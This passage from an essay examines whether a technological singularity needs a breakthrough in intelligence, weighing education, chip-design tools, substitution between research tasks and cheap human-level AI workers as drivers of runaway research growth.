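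Education could sustain exponential growth only if each generation's learning made the next generation learn proportionally faster. A child whose parents knew twice as much would have to learn twice as much in every hour at school, and Jones finds essentially no evidence of this. Better institutions might speed up research by helping researchers avoid repeating each other's work, but they would not change the growth exponent, which is 1 − β when the number of researchers is fixed.

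### Many narrow tools

Chip-layout software forms a much quicker loop than education does, because engineers use it to design chips that soon run better versions of it. The software doesn't need general intelligence to meet the explosion condition, and automating a fifth of chip research would be enough to reach the threshold.

That result assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks. At 0.5, perfect tools for a fifth of the tasks would make the same researchers about 1.6 times as productive, and the gain would then stop. Chip design seems closer to this second case, since the industry needed more and more engineers despite its tools.

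According to Epoch AI's essay, software libraries and laboratory equipment have already automated significant parts of research without causing an explosion. This is strong evidence that a few more such tools wouldn't cause one, but a collection large enough to cover almost every task still might.

Building that collection would be research. Somebody would have to notice which task was now the slowest, design a tool for it and connect the tool to the others. As long as people do this work, the loop can't go much faster than they can. If tools did this work too, the collection could take on new research problems without human help. It would then be reasonable to call the whole collection a general intelligence, even if no part of it was one.

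### What counts as a breakthrough in intelligence

The claim that a singularity needs a breakthrough in intelligence is therefore hard to judge until someone defines such a breakthrough. If any machine that replaces human thought counts, the claim is close to true by definition, because human minds will limit research until they are replaced or improved. But by that definition, chip-layout software and pocket calculators are also breakthroughs in intelligence.

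A singularity probably doesn't require greater intelligence, if that means minds above the human level. Enough cheap copies of ordinary researchers might cause runaway progress. Robots with human abilities could double the economy every year, and if they also did research, technology would accelerate too. 80,000 Hours expects feedback from chips and robots to change the world within 5 to 20 years even without superintelligence. It also describes AI workers that are no cleverer than people but think faster, copy themselves instantly and share everything they learn. Whether a million such workers count as above the human level depends on whether they are compared with one person or a whole profession.

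Machines could also take over research a few tasks at a time, until the feedback loop became strong enough to run away without any single "breakthrough" that people would recognise as the cause.

The strongest version of the claim consistent with these counterexamples is that a technological singularity requires a supply of research ability that can grow much faster than the human population, across nearly all the tasks that research involves. The minds that provide this ability need not be smarter than people, but they must have a similar range of abilities and cost little enough for economic output to pay for more of them.

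This version depends on research tasks being poor substitutes for one another. If a technology had returns as high as those for chips and research tasks that could easily replace each other, narrow tools might be enough to start a runaway loop, but nobody has yet found such a technology.
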